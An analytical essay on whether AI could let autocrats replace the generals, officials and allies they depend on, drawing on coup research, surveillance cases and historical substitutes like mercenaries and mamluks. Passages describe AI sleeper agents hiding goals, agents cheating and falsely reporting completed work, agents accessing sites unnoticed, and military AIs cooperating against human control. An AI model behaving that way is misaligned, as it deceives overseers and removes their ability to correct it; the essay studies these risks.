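A ruler who watches his generals closely still needs someone to command the troops. Replacing subordinates with machines would go further than surveillance, because allies have little to withhold if a machine can do their work. Gunitsky illustrates the temptation with a fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about a robot king, Murdas, who suspects his ministers, court and family and kills them all. When that does not help, he extends his own machinery into every corner of the capital until nobody is left to betray him. Then he falls asleep, and his dreams begin to conspire against him.

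An autocrat who hoped to do better than Murdas would need machines that could do his allies' work and would reliably follow his orders.

### The argument for a loyal AI workforce

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case that AI could both do the allies' work and obey the leader. Its first premise is that AI, with robots under its control, will be able to do the work of the soldiers, officials and laborers on whom dictators now rely. Forethought estimates that if AI systems became as efficient as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working around the clock.

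Institutions would then have to adopt these systems. Forethought expects armies and AI companies to adopt them for fear of falling behind their competitors. Governments might do so to improve services, or because a leader wants more loyal staff.

Finally, the systems would have to be loyal to one person. A leader has to keep earning the allegiance of human staff, whereas engineers could train an AI workforce to follow him unwaveringly. Forethought does not expect this by default, since many people will want AI in the army and the government to obey the law, but it describes scenarios in which it could happen. In one, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In another, a popular president demands that AI systems throughout the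 government prioritize presidential directives, with minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the president replaces staff with the loyal systems anyway.

Forethought intends the argument to apply to any political system, but the odds would differ in an autocracy. A ruler could more easily make robots loyal to himself, because courts and newspapers are less likely to insist that they obey the law. Getting the machines would be harder, because most autocracies cannot build them. The argument also requires the machines to be capable, adopted and loyal. If each condition had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all three would be only about 34%.

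Forethought points out that a plotter doesn't need to automate everything, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. This argument is more persuasive about seizing power than about keeping it, since someone who takes the palace with a few hundred robots still has to collect taxes and pay salaries.

### How likely is rule by a handful of people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus 2026), a pseudonymous post in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, and ignored every other path to that outcome, would put it at about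 12%. The ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

Davidson earlier estimated a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, according to Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. The two numbers measure different things, because a coup in one country would not necessarily give anyone control of the world.

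Most of the 23% involves heads of government. nonplus thinks the most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes through a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

The 23% estimate leaves open how AI would change the bargain between a ruler and his allies. If twenty-four people jointly controlled the world's AI systems, they would be a very small ruling coalition and might still be able to remove one another. The dictator of a middling country could also stop depending on his generals without coming close to controlling humanity's future, and the estimate would not cover that case.

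### Who makes the arrests?

Among the jobs that allies do, machines have the furthest to go in coercion. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Mei (2026) examines "intelligentization", Chinese security bodies' term for integrating AI into internal security work, and warns that it might create new vulnerabilities while removing old ones. One visible result is the patrol robots with 360-degree cameras that monitored a railway heritage park in Beijing in June 2026. They do roughly what a fixed surveillance camera does, but they can move.

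The Chinese Communist Party wants to go much further and have AI do the work of surveillance through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, with little human participation. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes the present system as corrupt, costly and labor-intensive.

Security forces already have machines that can hurt people, but humans decide when to use them. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb on a remote-controlled robot. In 2022 the Israeli army installed turrets in the West Bank that used AI to track targets and could fire tear gas and stun grenades on a soldier's command. Some military weapons find and strike radars without an operator, but there is no clear public record of a government using autonomous weapons against its own protesters.

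Lian's last-mile objection, that seeing dissent is different from suppressing it, therefore still holds in 2026. Lian also expects the burdens on autocrats to grow in unexpected ways, and one of these may be the extra work that surveillance creates. In the earlier example of a million people, a system that is 99% accurate flags about 10,000 innocent people along with ten real threats. Two officers who question eight people a day between them would need about 1,250 days to get through the list. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, a regime must either have people verify each alert, which creates a backlog, or let the system act alone, in which case even a small error rate wrongs thousands of people.

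Better software shortens the list. For example, a second, independent check of the same accuracy would cut it to about 110 names, which the same two officers could work through in two weeks. But no list would have helped Iran's rulers much in January 2026, when the crowds were already in the streets.

People censor themselves when they fear they may be watched on camera, so the state gets far more obedience than it could enforce through punishment. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a dictator's dividend and warn that it disappears once people see the system fail, as Iranian women did when they kept breaking the dress code in front of the cameras. The ruler then needs police again to enforce the rules.

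The reply to Lian is that robots will eventually close the gap, and cost would probably not prevent it. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. A force of 10,000 robots running nonstop would cost about $1.6 billion a year at the higher price and less than $90 million at the lower one, which even a middling autocracy could afford. Forethought accepts that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every physical task.

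A regime might not have to wait that long. Arresting someone in a crowd takes dexterity and judgment, whereas a drone that fires into the crowd needs little of either. Machines may therefore replace soldiers first in the most violent work, which is also where soldiers are most likely to refuse orders. A ruler in Ceaușescu's position could then use machines to carry out a massacre that his army refused to commit, though he would still need people to govern the city the next day.

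### Half the government

Office work is easier to automate, and the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that AI agents would run half of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The agents are to make and carry out decisions autonomously. Ministers and directors general will be judged partly on how quickly they adopt the change.

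So far the government has launched only four agents, which handle procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to Dubai Media Office. The cabinet later approved a list of services for the first phase and a program to train 80,000 federal employees, the office also reports. These are the government's own announcements, and there are no results to judge yet. Using agents for half of operations also doesn't mean replacing half of the officials. The prime minister promised to train federal employees to use the agents, and the announcement mentioned no dismissals.

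Members of the ruling families and their ministers keep their places under the plan. The president's brother, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, oversees it, and the minister of cabinet affairs chairs the task force. But the plan makes it harder for everyone below these two to delay, because a minister who does so will now get a poor assessment. The cabinet also approved a policy for sharing service data among federal bodies, local bodies and private firms. If the policy worked as intended, it would link some of the separate records that, in Nagawa's account, protect officials from a leader looking for disloyal ones.

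Russia has a prediction but no comparable plan. At a Moscow conference in April 2025, the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that AI could definitely replace half of the country's officials, and perhaps more, according to www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence can reduce the number of officials in Russia by 50%* (2025). He excluded doctors and teachers. The Moscow Times (2025) reports more narrowly that he meant officials who do simple, routine work. The difference matters because people who do routine work are seldom members of the ruling coalition. One clerk who stamps permits has almost no leverage, though all the clerks might have a good deal if they went on strike together.

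Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, objected in September 2025 that AI has no conscience and that the state must not hand it decisions requiring conscience and responsibility. A week earlier, Albania had announced an AI-generated minister, Diella, to handle public contracts. Volodin's objection is a sound reason for caution, but it would not deter every autocrat, since soldiers with less conscience would have helped Ceaușescu in December 1989.

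AI may also let a state do more work without replacing anyone. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could realistically provide enough labor to enforce a broad Chinese law that took effect in the summer of 2026. The law requires schools to teach in Mandarin and forbids parents to instill ideas that do not favor ethnic unity. Using AI to enforce it would not take any existing official's job, because no state had enough inspectors to listen in on family conversations. Local police would have more homes to visit, and the allies' leverage need not fall.

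### Presenters, reports and taxes

Propaganda needs fewer people than it did. Margarita Simonyan, the editor-in-chief of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that a significant share of its presenters are not real people and that the channel generates their faces and voices. Synthetic presenters cannot protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she ran onto a Russian news set with an anti-war sign. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, argues that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency but also helps activists organize and expose corruption.

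Replacing presenters with AI does not replace the allies who lend a ruler legitimacy. When a general appears beside the leader at a parade, the other generals can take it as evidence of his support because he could have stayed away. An AI-generated video of him gives them no such evidence and may make them wonder where he is. Fellow insiders are the most important audience here and the hardest to fool with a fabricated ally.

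AI is more promising for a ruler as a way to gather and analyze information. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, Hong Kong announced plans for an AI "City Brain" and Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that had misused its Claude models from December 2025. A model can now do work that once took many analysts, though in this case a foreign company was able to see the operation and stop it. Weber expects the Party to set up a national digital command center as well, which would collect data that provincial security chiefs might otherwise withhold.

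The tax agent in the Emirates could likewise reduce a ruler's dependence on tax officials, but not on the business owners whose profits it audits. Those owners lose leverage only if the state can earn money without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to heed its citizens. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Davidson similarly argues that once AI does the work, a country no longer needs healthy and empowered citizens to compete internationally.

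An autocracy that lived on AI profits would draw its income from fewer sources, though none does so yet and this remains a projection. A government that collects equal amounts of tax from 50,000 firms loses almost nothing when one closes, but one that relies equally on three data-center operators loses a third of its revenue if one stops paying. The ruler would therefore depend less on business owners as a group and heavily on those three operators.

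### Machines that nobody can frighten

Even if AI could do all of this work, a dictator would still need it to obey. Dictators have usually relied on fear to make subordinates obey, and in *Nexus* (2024) the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that fear does not work on algorithms. If a chatbot on the Russian internet mentioned war crimes by Russian troops, the security services could block it or threaten its makers, but the chatbot itself has no body to imprison or family to threaten.

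Harari also thinks a regime would struggle to teach a machine doublespeak. The Russian constitution guarantees freedom of thought and speech, but Russian officials know not to rely on that. An AI system trained to uphold the constitution might apply those guarantees literally. Engineers would have to specify which of the state's promises to ignore, and few officials would want to put that in writing.

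The argument is right about terror but overstates how much a ruler needs it. Rulers use fear to get obedience from people whose minds they cannot change directly. Engineers can retrain a model and test it in thousands of invented crises, which no ruler can do with a general. A model that cannot be afraid might also give a dictator some of the bad news that frightened subordinates hide.

Terror has one advantage over retraining, because punishing one person can change how others behave. The men who survived Saddam Hussein's 1979 purge learned how to behave by watching others being taken from the room. Deleting one faulty model doesn't change the rest, so engineers have to find and correct the same fault in each of them. The ruler can still terrorize the engineers, but then he depends on frightened people again.

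### How reliable are AI agents?

Training can replace fear only to the extent that it works reliably. A ruler could test a system before relying on it, but the tests might reveal little about its loyalty. Forethought points out that researchers have already demonstrated AI "sleeper agents," which hide their true goals until they can act on them.

A model with hidden loyalties would behave well in tests and differently once deployed. An autocrat who asked it about its loyalties could not rely on the answer, just as he could not rely on a minister's.

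Small failure rates also add up. If, for example, an agent cheated on 1% of its jobs to look successful, and the jobs were independent, there would be about a 63% chance that it cheated on at least one of 100 jobs. Most of these cases would probably be trivial. But an agent working through a censor's backlog might report removing posts it had never read, and the ruler would again have subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear.

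Owners can also miss what their agents are doing. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission earlier that year. Görgen writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that the company did not notice at the time. A security ministry with fewer skilled engineers would presumably notice less.

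*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) argues that AI systems pose risks but are not rebelling. The distinction matters somewhat to a ruler, because an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut to finish its task isn't conspiring with his rivals. The officials it replaces also lie and steal. For now, AI agents are probably a better substitute for a dishonest clerk than for a bodyguard, because one serious failure in a bodyguard's job could kill the ruler.

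Copies of one model would also be more likely than soldiers to fail all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 5% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd. About 50 refuse, and the other 950 can still clear the square. If 1,000 robots run the same model, and it has a 5% chance of refusing or misreading the order, there is a 95% chance that they all fire and a 5% chance that none do. Soldiers influence one another, as they did in Romania, so their refusals aren't really independent. Even so, a few early refusals may warn a ruler that his army is wavering, and he would get no such warning from identical machines. He could buy several different models, but he would then have to keep all of them loyal.

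### Whose orders?

A machine that always obeys is still dangerous to the ruler if it obeys someone else. Forethought's argument concerns loyalty to the head of an institution, but an army has many commanders. A coup today needs officers who will follow the plotter and soldiers who will follow the officers. If robots replaced the soldiers and obeyed whichever officer commanded them, a plotting general would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing orders.

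In the one-year example from earlier, the allies win the whole pot of 100 if a revolt succeeds and lose 20 if it fails. Suppose a general's troops would follow him into a revolt half the time, and that he would win six times in ten if they did.

| Who fights for the general | Odds of a successful revolt | Least the allies accept |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, who follow him half the time | 0.3 | 16 |
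| Machines that obey their local commander | 0.6 | 52 |
| Machines that obey only the ruler | 0 | 0 |

The same robots could therefore more than triple what the ruler must pay his allies, or reduce it to nothing, depending on how engineers set the chain of command. Similarly, clerks who can leak or stall place some restraint on a minister, and agents that answered only to him would remove it. Automating the lower ranks but not the top ones could make individual allies stronger.

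A ruler would want the machines to answer to him alone, but that is hard to specify. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) lists situations in which deference to human authority breaks down, including when the chain of command is unclear or slow, or when someone has compromised the authority. Khrushchev's fall in 1964 was such a case. His colleagues called him back from a holiday, and the Party's Central Committee then voted him out. Machines built to obey the Party's lawful leadership would have changed sides with the vote. His colleagues would have had good reason to oppose buying machines built to obey Khrushchev personally, because those would have defended him against the rest of the leadership.

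An army on the move would also find it impractical to refer each order to the ruler. If he lets commanders give orders themselves to save time, he returns to the situation in the middle row of the table, at least until he notices what they are doing.

### Rules against helping with a power grab

Some developers try to make their models refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a 2026 document that sets out how its models should behave, says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate and that replacing those people with AI could remove a check. It therefore asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, rules out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance.

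If such rules worked perfectly, the allies would in effect keep the leverage they had from being able to withdraw their cooperation, because AI would refuse the orders that people used to refuse. The intelligence operation that misused Claude shows that the rules do not keep every government out, although the developer eventually stopped it. The rules are also hard to write. Davidson points out that if AI refuses illegal orders, much depends on how engineers turn the law into instructions, and that legal orders can have intolerable results. An autocrat can usually change the law first, so a model that refused only illegal orders would not protect his generals once he had issued a decree against them.

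A state that disliked these rules could build a model without them. China can train one from scratch, and other states could retrain a model whose weights are public. Russia's security services would be unlikely to use a system that refused to help with persecution if they had one that didn't. The developers' rules therefore restrain only regimes that rent the best American models, and perhaps only while the alternatives are noticeably worse.

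Leaving out the rules removes a model's principled refusals, but the model could still cheat or misread an order. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every army eventually to depend on AI for protection against other armies' AI. Developers will probably train these systems in broadly similar ways, and Cotra argues that this training could easily give them incentives to undermine human control. In the extreme case, the systems running the American and Chinese armies might cooperate against both governments. This danger is much more distant than a censorship agent falsifying its figures, but an autocrat who copies the usual training methods would be exposed to both.

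The one-year example gives a rough idea of how reliable the machines would have to be. The ruler keeps 72 if he shares with his allies and 90 if he expels them and the machines do their work. If the expulsion goes smoothly but a failure of the machines would cost him everything, he gains by replacing the allies only if the chance of failure is below 20%. The better he can watch his allies, the less he gains by replacing them. If AI can also expose plots, sharing leaves him with 96. Machines that yielded 90 would then leave him worse off even if they never failed, and machines that yielded the full 100 would have to fail less than 4% of the time.

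## What happened when earlier rulers found substitutes for elite support?

No ruler has yet handed all his allies' work to machines, so nobody knows how often the machines would fail. But rulers have reduced their dependence on allies in other ways. Some relied on oil revenue or a foreign army, and others bought boys as slaves and raised them as soldiers. Each method gave the ruler money or force that his own generals, landowners and officials did not control, which is roughly what an autocrat would want from AI.

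### Measuring one leader's power

To study whether oil or aid frees a ruler from his coalition, researchers need to measure how free he is. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built an index for this purpose, based on eight yes-or-no questions about each dictator in each year from 1946 to 2010. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda sort the questions into two groups.

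| Army and police | Party and government |
|---|---|
| Does he personally control the security apparatus? | Does access to high office depend on loyalty to him? |
| Has he created a paramilitary force or guard loyal to himself? | Did he create a new party after taking power? |
| Does he promote loyal officers or force others to retire? | Does he control appointments to the party's executive committee? |
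| Does he imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial? | Is that committee a rubber stamp, or missing altogether? |

Geddes and her co-authors built the index using item response theory, a method also used to score tests. It assumes that each dictator has a level of personal power that nobody can observe directly, and it estimates that level, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the pattern of yes-or-no answers. Questions that sharply separate powerful leaders from constrained ones count for more.

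In a hypothetical example, half of leaders are unconstrained and half are constrained. Nine in ten unconstrained leaders control military promotions, but only one in ten constrained leaders do. Founding a party is weaker evidence of being unconstrained, because 40% of unconstrained leaders and 20% of constrained leaders have done it. A leader who controls promotions but has not founded a party therefore has an 87% chance of being unconstrained. The chance is only 18% for a leader who has founded a party but leaves promotions to the army, although both leaders meet one of the two criteria.

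Average personalism in dictatorships worldwide rose fairly steadily between 1950 and 2010. Under a single leader, it usually rises quickly in the early years and more slowly after about 20 years. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda also find that new dictators tend to focus on the army and police before the party. Most never complete this process, since the median dictator lasts only five years.

Nearly all eight questions are about whether colleagues could organize against the leader and threaten to remove him. None covers whether he could collect taxes or run the railways without them. A ruler with a score close to 1 may still depend heavily on other people's work. If AI made him less dependent on his ministries, the index would probably miss much of that change until he used the freedom to purge someone.

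### Oil, aid and foreign investment

Oil is the most obvious source of money that needs little cooperation. A government can collect it from a handful of companies, without persuading merchants or landowners to pay taxes. Personalist regimes rely more on natural resources than other autocracies do. This may be because oil pays for patronage and lets a leader avoid building parties and councils, or because personalist leaders choose to pump more oil when a diversified economy would make their rivals rich.

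Fails, in *Oil income and the personalization of autocratic politics*, tried to separate the two explanations by looking at the order of events. Increases in oil income tended to come before increases in personalism, which supports the first explanation. That order doesn't quite rule out the second, because a leader who was already planning to sideline his allies might expand production beforehand to pay for it. A jump in the world oil price would be a cleaner test because few dictators can cause one.

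Oil also makes holding power more valuable to everyone else. In the one-year example from earlier, a ruler and his allies produced 100 together, and he could get 60 without them. If oil adds 100 for whoever is in power, the total becomes 200 and he can get 160 alone. Allies with a 0.4 chance of winning a revolt will now demand 68, because there is more to win. Their work is still worth only 40 to him, so he would rather expel them. To make keeping them worthwhile, he must first cut their chance of winning to about 0.27, perhaps by spending some of the oil money on a loyal guard.

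Foreign aid seems similar to oil revenue because it mostly goes to governments, and a ruler who receives money for a hospital can spend what he had set aside for it on his guards. Foreign direct investment, in which a foreign company builds or buys a business in the country, requires more people to cooperate. Investors want protection against confiscation, and their local partners gain their own money, contacts abroad and a way to leave. Political scientists who tested both therefore expected aid to strengthen the ruler and investment to strengthen his allies. They used the eight-question index, with aid data from 1960 to 2010 and investment data from 1970 to 2010, and compared each leader's scores across years.

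The researchers found much less than they expected. Total aid had no significant link with personalism. Economic aid was linked to more personalism during the Cold War, when donors were less concerned with democracy, but a typical large increase in aid (one standard deviation) went with a rise of only 0.015 on the scale from 0 to 1. More foreign investment went with less personalism, but the effect was only 0.012 and almost vanished when the researchers left out Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko. Part of the problem is that most dictators' scores change little while they are in office, so comparing the same leader over time leaves little variation to explain.

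The results for individual questions were more interesting. A large increase in aid raised the chance that a leader had his own paramilitary force by about four percentage points. A large increase in foreign investment lowered the chance of military purges by three points and the chance that the leader controlled promotions by slightly less. With eight questions and two kinds of money, there were 16 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance. Even so, the paramilitary result is what the oil example suggests, since a ruler with spare money benefits from spending it to reduce the risk of a revolt.

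Egypt shows how foreign investment could help a ruler's allies. Under Hosni Mubarak, the army expanded its business interests through partnerships with foreign and private companies and kept control of its internal organization. In February 2011, during mass protests in Cairo, its officers let Mubarak fall and took over the government.

Together, the studies suggest that who receives outside money matters more than how much there is. If it reaches the ruler first, he can use it to pay for guards, but if it reaches his generals first, they have their own income to fall back on. An economy that ran on AI could have either effect, depending on whether the president's office or the army's holding companies owned the data centers.

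### Foreign patrons

A ruler can also get military support from abroad. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite Andrew Boutton's finding that defense alliances make purges of the elite more likely, because dictators expect their ally to send help. They also cite Adam Casey's finding that Soviet sponsorship made it easier for client regimes to adopt measures against coups. A general who could seize the capital has much less leverage if foreign troops would come to retake it.

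The patron then holds the leverage that the general has lost. Mohammad Najibullah, Moscow's client in Afghanistan, surprised many observers by surviving for three years after Soviet troops left in February 1989. Soviet fuel, weapons and cash kept arriving, and he used them to pay militias that might otherwise have turned on him. Moscow ended the aid at the start of 1992. Within months Abdul Rashid Dostum, his most important militia commander, changed sides, and the government fell in April.

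A patron may also decide it prefers a different ruler. Sultan Said bin Taimur of Oman depended on British officers to lead his army in a war against rebels, which he was gradually losing. In July 1970 his son Qaboos deposed him with British help, and Said spent the rest of his life in exile in London.

### Hired guards

Rulers who hire foreigners individually avoid some of this dependence on another government. In 988, when the Byzantine emperor Basil II faced a revolt by his leading generals, Vladimir, the ruler of Kiev, sent him about 6,000 warriors in return for marriage to Basil's sister. The warriors helped Basil crush the revolt, and he kept them as the core of what became the Varangian Guard. Basil, who is probably the most successful example of a ruler replacing his allies, reigned until 1025 and broke the power of several great landowning families.

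Foreign guards suited an emperor because they had few relatives among the nobility and no realistic hope of taking the throne themselves. A plotter had to win them over with money, and the emperor usually had more of it. Hiring them removed much of the guardianship dilemma, but only at the gates that loyal guards were watching. In 1081 the general Alexios Komnenos entered Constantinople by winning over German mercenaries who held one stretch of the walls, and the emperor gave up his throne even though his Varangian guards had stayed loyal.

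The Gulf monarchies still hire foreigners for their security forces. Bahrain, where a Sunni family rules a mostly Shia population, recruits Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen. In 2011, after Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the government, Bahrain's own forces cleared the main protest site in the capital. Recruits with no relatives among the protesters are presumably less likely to refuse an order than Romania's soldiers were in 1989.

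But the ruling families give many of the most important commands to their own relatives, who have the best chance of taking the throne. Hiring foreign soldiers weakens the leverage of the local population, which would otherwise supply the troops, and does little to change the princes' bargain with one another.

### Soldiers bought as slaves

Some medieval Muslim rulers built a new military elite. From the ninth century they bought large numbers of boys and young men from non-Muslim peoples, at first mostly Turks from Central Asia, converted them to Islam and trained them as cavalry. These soldiers were called mamluks, from the Arabic for "owned". A mamluk had no family nearby and owed his career to the master who had bought and trained him. He could not pass his status on to his sons, so in principle the mamluks could never become a hereditary nobility.

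The caliph al-Mu'tasim, who came to power in 833, relied heavily on such troops and moved his court to a new capital, Samarra, partly to separate them from the people of Baghdad. The system served him well until he died of an illness in 842. In 861 Turkish officers murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and over the next nine years the army deposed three more caliphs.

Egypt's sultans had a similar experience with the mamluks, whom they had used as a substitute for the old elite. Turanshah inherited his father's mamluks in 1249 and began to promote his own followers over them. The mamluks killed him in 1250, and their commanders then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

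Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, looked for an effect of such armies on how long rulers reigned. Until sometime in the tenth century, reigns in Western Europe and the Islamic Middle East were about equally long. After that, reigns in Western Europe became longer, partly because kings there were less likely to be overthrown.

Their explanation starts with the weakness of European kings. The Germanic kingdoms that followed the Roman Empire raised little in taxes and could not pay large armies. Charlemagne therefore required landholders to provide soldiers, and later kings depended on lords who had their own land and armed men. The lords could resist a king who broke his promises, so kings learned to bargain with them. Muslim rulers who could import an army had less need to bargain with local notables, who had less power to restrain them and less reason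 to defend them. This is much the same as Myerson's claim that a ruler gains from having a court strong enough to depose him, supported here by evidence from several centuries of kings.

A fairly small difference in the risk of overthrow can produce a visible gap in the average length of reigns. For illustration, a ruler with a 4% chance each year of dying naturally and a 4% chance of being overthrown would reign for about 12.5 years on average. If the risk of overthrow fell to 2%, the average would rise to nearly 17 years without kings becoming any healthier.

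Historians have objected mostly to the word "feudal". *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, a post on the academic blog Broadstreet, calls the divergence in reigns a simple and powerful finding, but it opens with the medievalist Elizabeth Brown's 1974 demand that her colleagues depose "the tyrant feudalism". Morillo, in *Conceptual Tools and Historical Patterns in World History*, reports that specialists in medieval history are rapidly abandoning the term. Some also doubt that any revolution took place. They argue that Charlemagne's formal charters make his age look more orderly than it was, which makes the period after it look more chaotic by comparison.

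This dispute doesn't undermine the finding about reigns, which rests on dates of accession and death or overthrow, but the explanation is less secure. Western European kings differed from Muslim rulers in other ways too. Many kingdoms came to pass the crown to the eldest son, while brothers, uncles and cousins often had good claims in Muslim dynasties. A clear heir gives relatives less reason to plot, regardless of who supplies the army. Blaydes and Chaney have shown that reign lengths in the two regions diverged at about the time their armies began to differ. That timing is suggestive, but it leaves several possible causes.

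In separate work on mamluk landholding, Blaydes describes a system that undermined itself. Because a mamluk's sons could not inherit his position, he had good reason to take what he could from the state while in office. Over time, land moved out of the state's control and into religious endowments and other more private arrangements. The rule meant to keep the soldiers dependent on the state thus encouraged them to strip it of resources.

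### What personalist rule costs

A ruler who escapes his coalition may end up ruling a poorer country. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared economic growth in 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. On average, democracies grew by 2.4% a year, autocracies with working parties, councils or other checks by 2.31%, and personalist autocracies by 1.37%. Over 50 years, an economy growing at 2.31% roughly triples, while one growing at 1.37% roughly doubles.

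Raw averages could mislead, since a slump may bring a strongman to power rather than result from his rule. Blattman and colleagues therefore compared countries before and after a change of regime, controlling for each country's income in the previous four years. A move from democracy to personalist autocracy was associated with a loss of about 1% of GDP in the first year, while a move to an autocracy with checks on the leader made no clear difference.

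Whether personalist rulers slow growth depends on how personalism is measured. Two of the six measures tested show a clear growth penalty. One tracks how many offices the ruler holds and whether the army or party can constrain him, and the other counts the branches of government that can veto a policy change. The index of Geddes, Wright and Frantz shows no penalty. Correlations among the six measures are only 0.12 to 0.46. This makes it risky to conclude that oil slows growth by making rulers personalist, because the oil and growth findings use different definitions of personalism.

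Where the penalty appears, fear among investors probably explains part of it. On the measure that tracks offices and constraints, private investment is about 4.5% lower after a move to personalist rule than after a move to an autocracy with checks, while public investment is no lower. Riots are also about nine percentage points more likely in a given year. On the veto measure, fewer children go to school and more die young. AI might improve a ruler's information about his economy, but it would not reassure a factory owner who thinks the ruler will confiscate the factory.

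The penalty is unlikely to deter the ruler. In the one-year example, he kept 72 out of 100 by sharing with his allies and 90 by replacing them with AI. If replacing them slowed growth by one percentage point a year, he would still keep more each year for about 22 years. Few dictators can expect to last that long, so the loss would fall mainly on the public and the next ruler.

### How AI compares

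Each of these substitutes solved one problem for the ruler and left him exposed to whoever supplied it or served in it.

| Substitute | Who supplies it | Who can withhold it | Can it act for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil revenue | Oil companies and foreign buyers | Foreign buyers, by imposing sanctions | No |
| Foreign aid | Donor governments | The donors | No |
| A patron's army | Another state | The patron | Yes, on the patron's orders |
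| Hired guards | Recruits from abroad | The guards | Yes, by changing sides |
| Mamluks | Slave traders, and the commanders who train the recruits | The mamluks | Yes, even by taking the throne |
| AI | Developers, chip makers and engineers | Foreign suppliers, if the ruler rents it, and the engineers who maintain it | Partly, since it can cheat or misread orders, and researchers disagree about how much further it could go |

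Oil revenue pays soldiers and officials but doesn't do their work, so a ruler with plenty of oil still has a coalition, though one that depends on him more. AI could both bring in money and do some of the work that soldiers and officials are paid to do. That would be a larger change than any Fails measured, and the modest effects of aid and investment are a poor guide to its size.

A supplier can take away rented AI, just as a patron can withdraw its army. Running a copy on the ruler's own machines would avoid that, but the copy would slowly fall behind newer models, and the machines would need spare parts. Najibullah's three years suggest that a regime can survive for a while on what its patron left behind and then collapse quickly.

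The mamluks are the closest match to AI, since they were trained from the start to serve one master. Many of the reasons they turned on their rulers don't apply to software. A model needs no salary, has no family to provide for and gains nothing from owning land, so the slow plunder that Blaydes describes would have to come from the people around it.

The way Mamluks were trained is a closer parallel to AI. They were loyal to the man who had raised them, so Turanshah could not simply inherit his father's. He might have survived if he could have retrained them within a month to obey him. A new autocrat could do that with an AI system, if the engineers cooperated and he could tell whether the retraining had worked. Mamluk commanders also bought and trained their own men, who followed them in fights against the sultan. A security minister allowed to train his own AI agents would have a similar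 private force, so a cautious ruler would want all the training done in one place, by people he trusted.

Samarra also shows that the danger can take decades to appear. Al-Mu'tasim came to power 28 years before his guard murdered his son, and nothing that happened to him would have warned him of it. Even if AI served an autocrat reliably for ten years, his successor could inherit systems that somebody else knew how to command.

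## Do the people who build and run the AI systems gain the leverage the old allies lose?

An autocrat who replaces officials and officers with AI systems needs people to run those systems, and those people might bargain with him as his old allies did. Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier make this case in *The AI Autocrat* (Foreign Affairs, October 2026). They call these people "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that auctioned the empire to the highest bidder in 193 AD.

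### How engineers could blind a ruler

The argument begins with a dictator who buys software to sort intercepted messages and camera footage, and dismisses many of the officers who did this work. He can tell whether a general has won a battle but not whether the software works properly, so he has to rely on the few engineers who maintain it to tell him.

As Gunitsky explains, the engineers who run an autocrat's AI systems control much of what he knows. They decide which information reaches him, how it is presented and which threats the system flags. They can also change what the system censors and whom the police arrest, possibly without the autocrat or his aides noticing.

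Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a future version of Prigozhin's march on Moscow in which the ruler gets his news from software that sorts intercepted calls and combines regional reports into a dashboard. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could let alerts arrive a few hours late or make a recognition system fail at the wrong moment. Those hours could decide the outcome, since Prigozhin's men came within about 200 kilometers of Moscow in a day.

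The one-year example from earlier gives a rough estimate of this power. Surveillance cut the allies' share from 28 to 4, so the ruler would give the engineers up to 24 a year to keep it running, the same amount his allies lost. If the ruler and the engineers split the 24 evenly, the engineers would get 12 and the ruler would keep 84, still more than the 72 he had before he bought the system.

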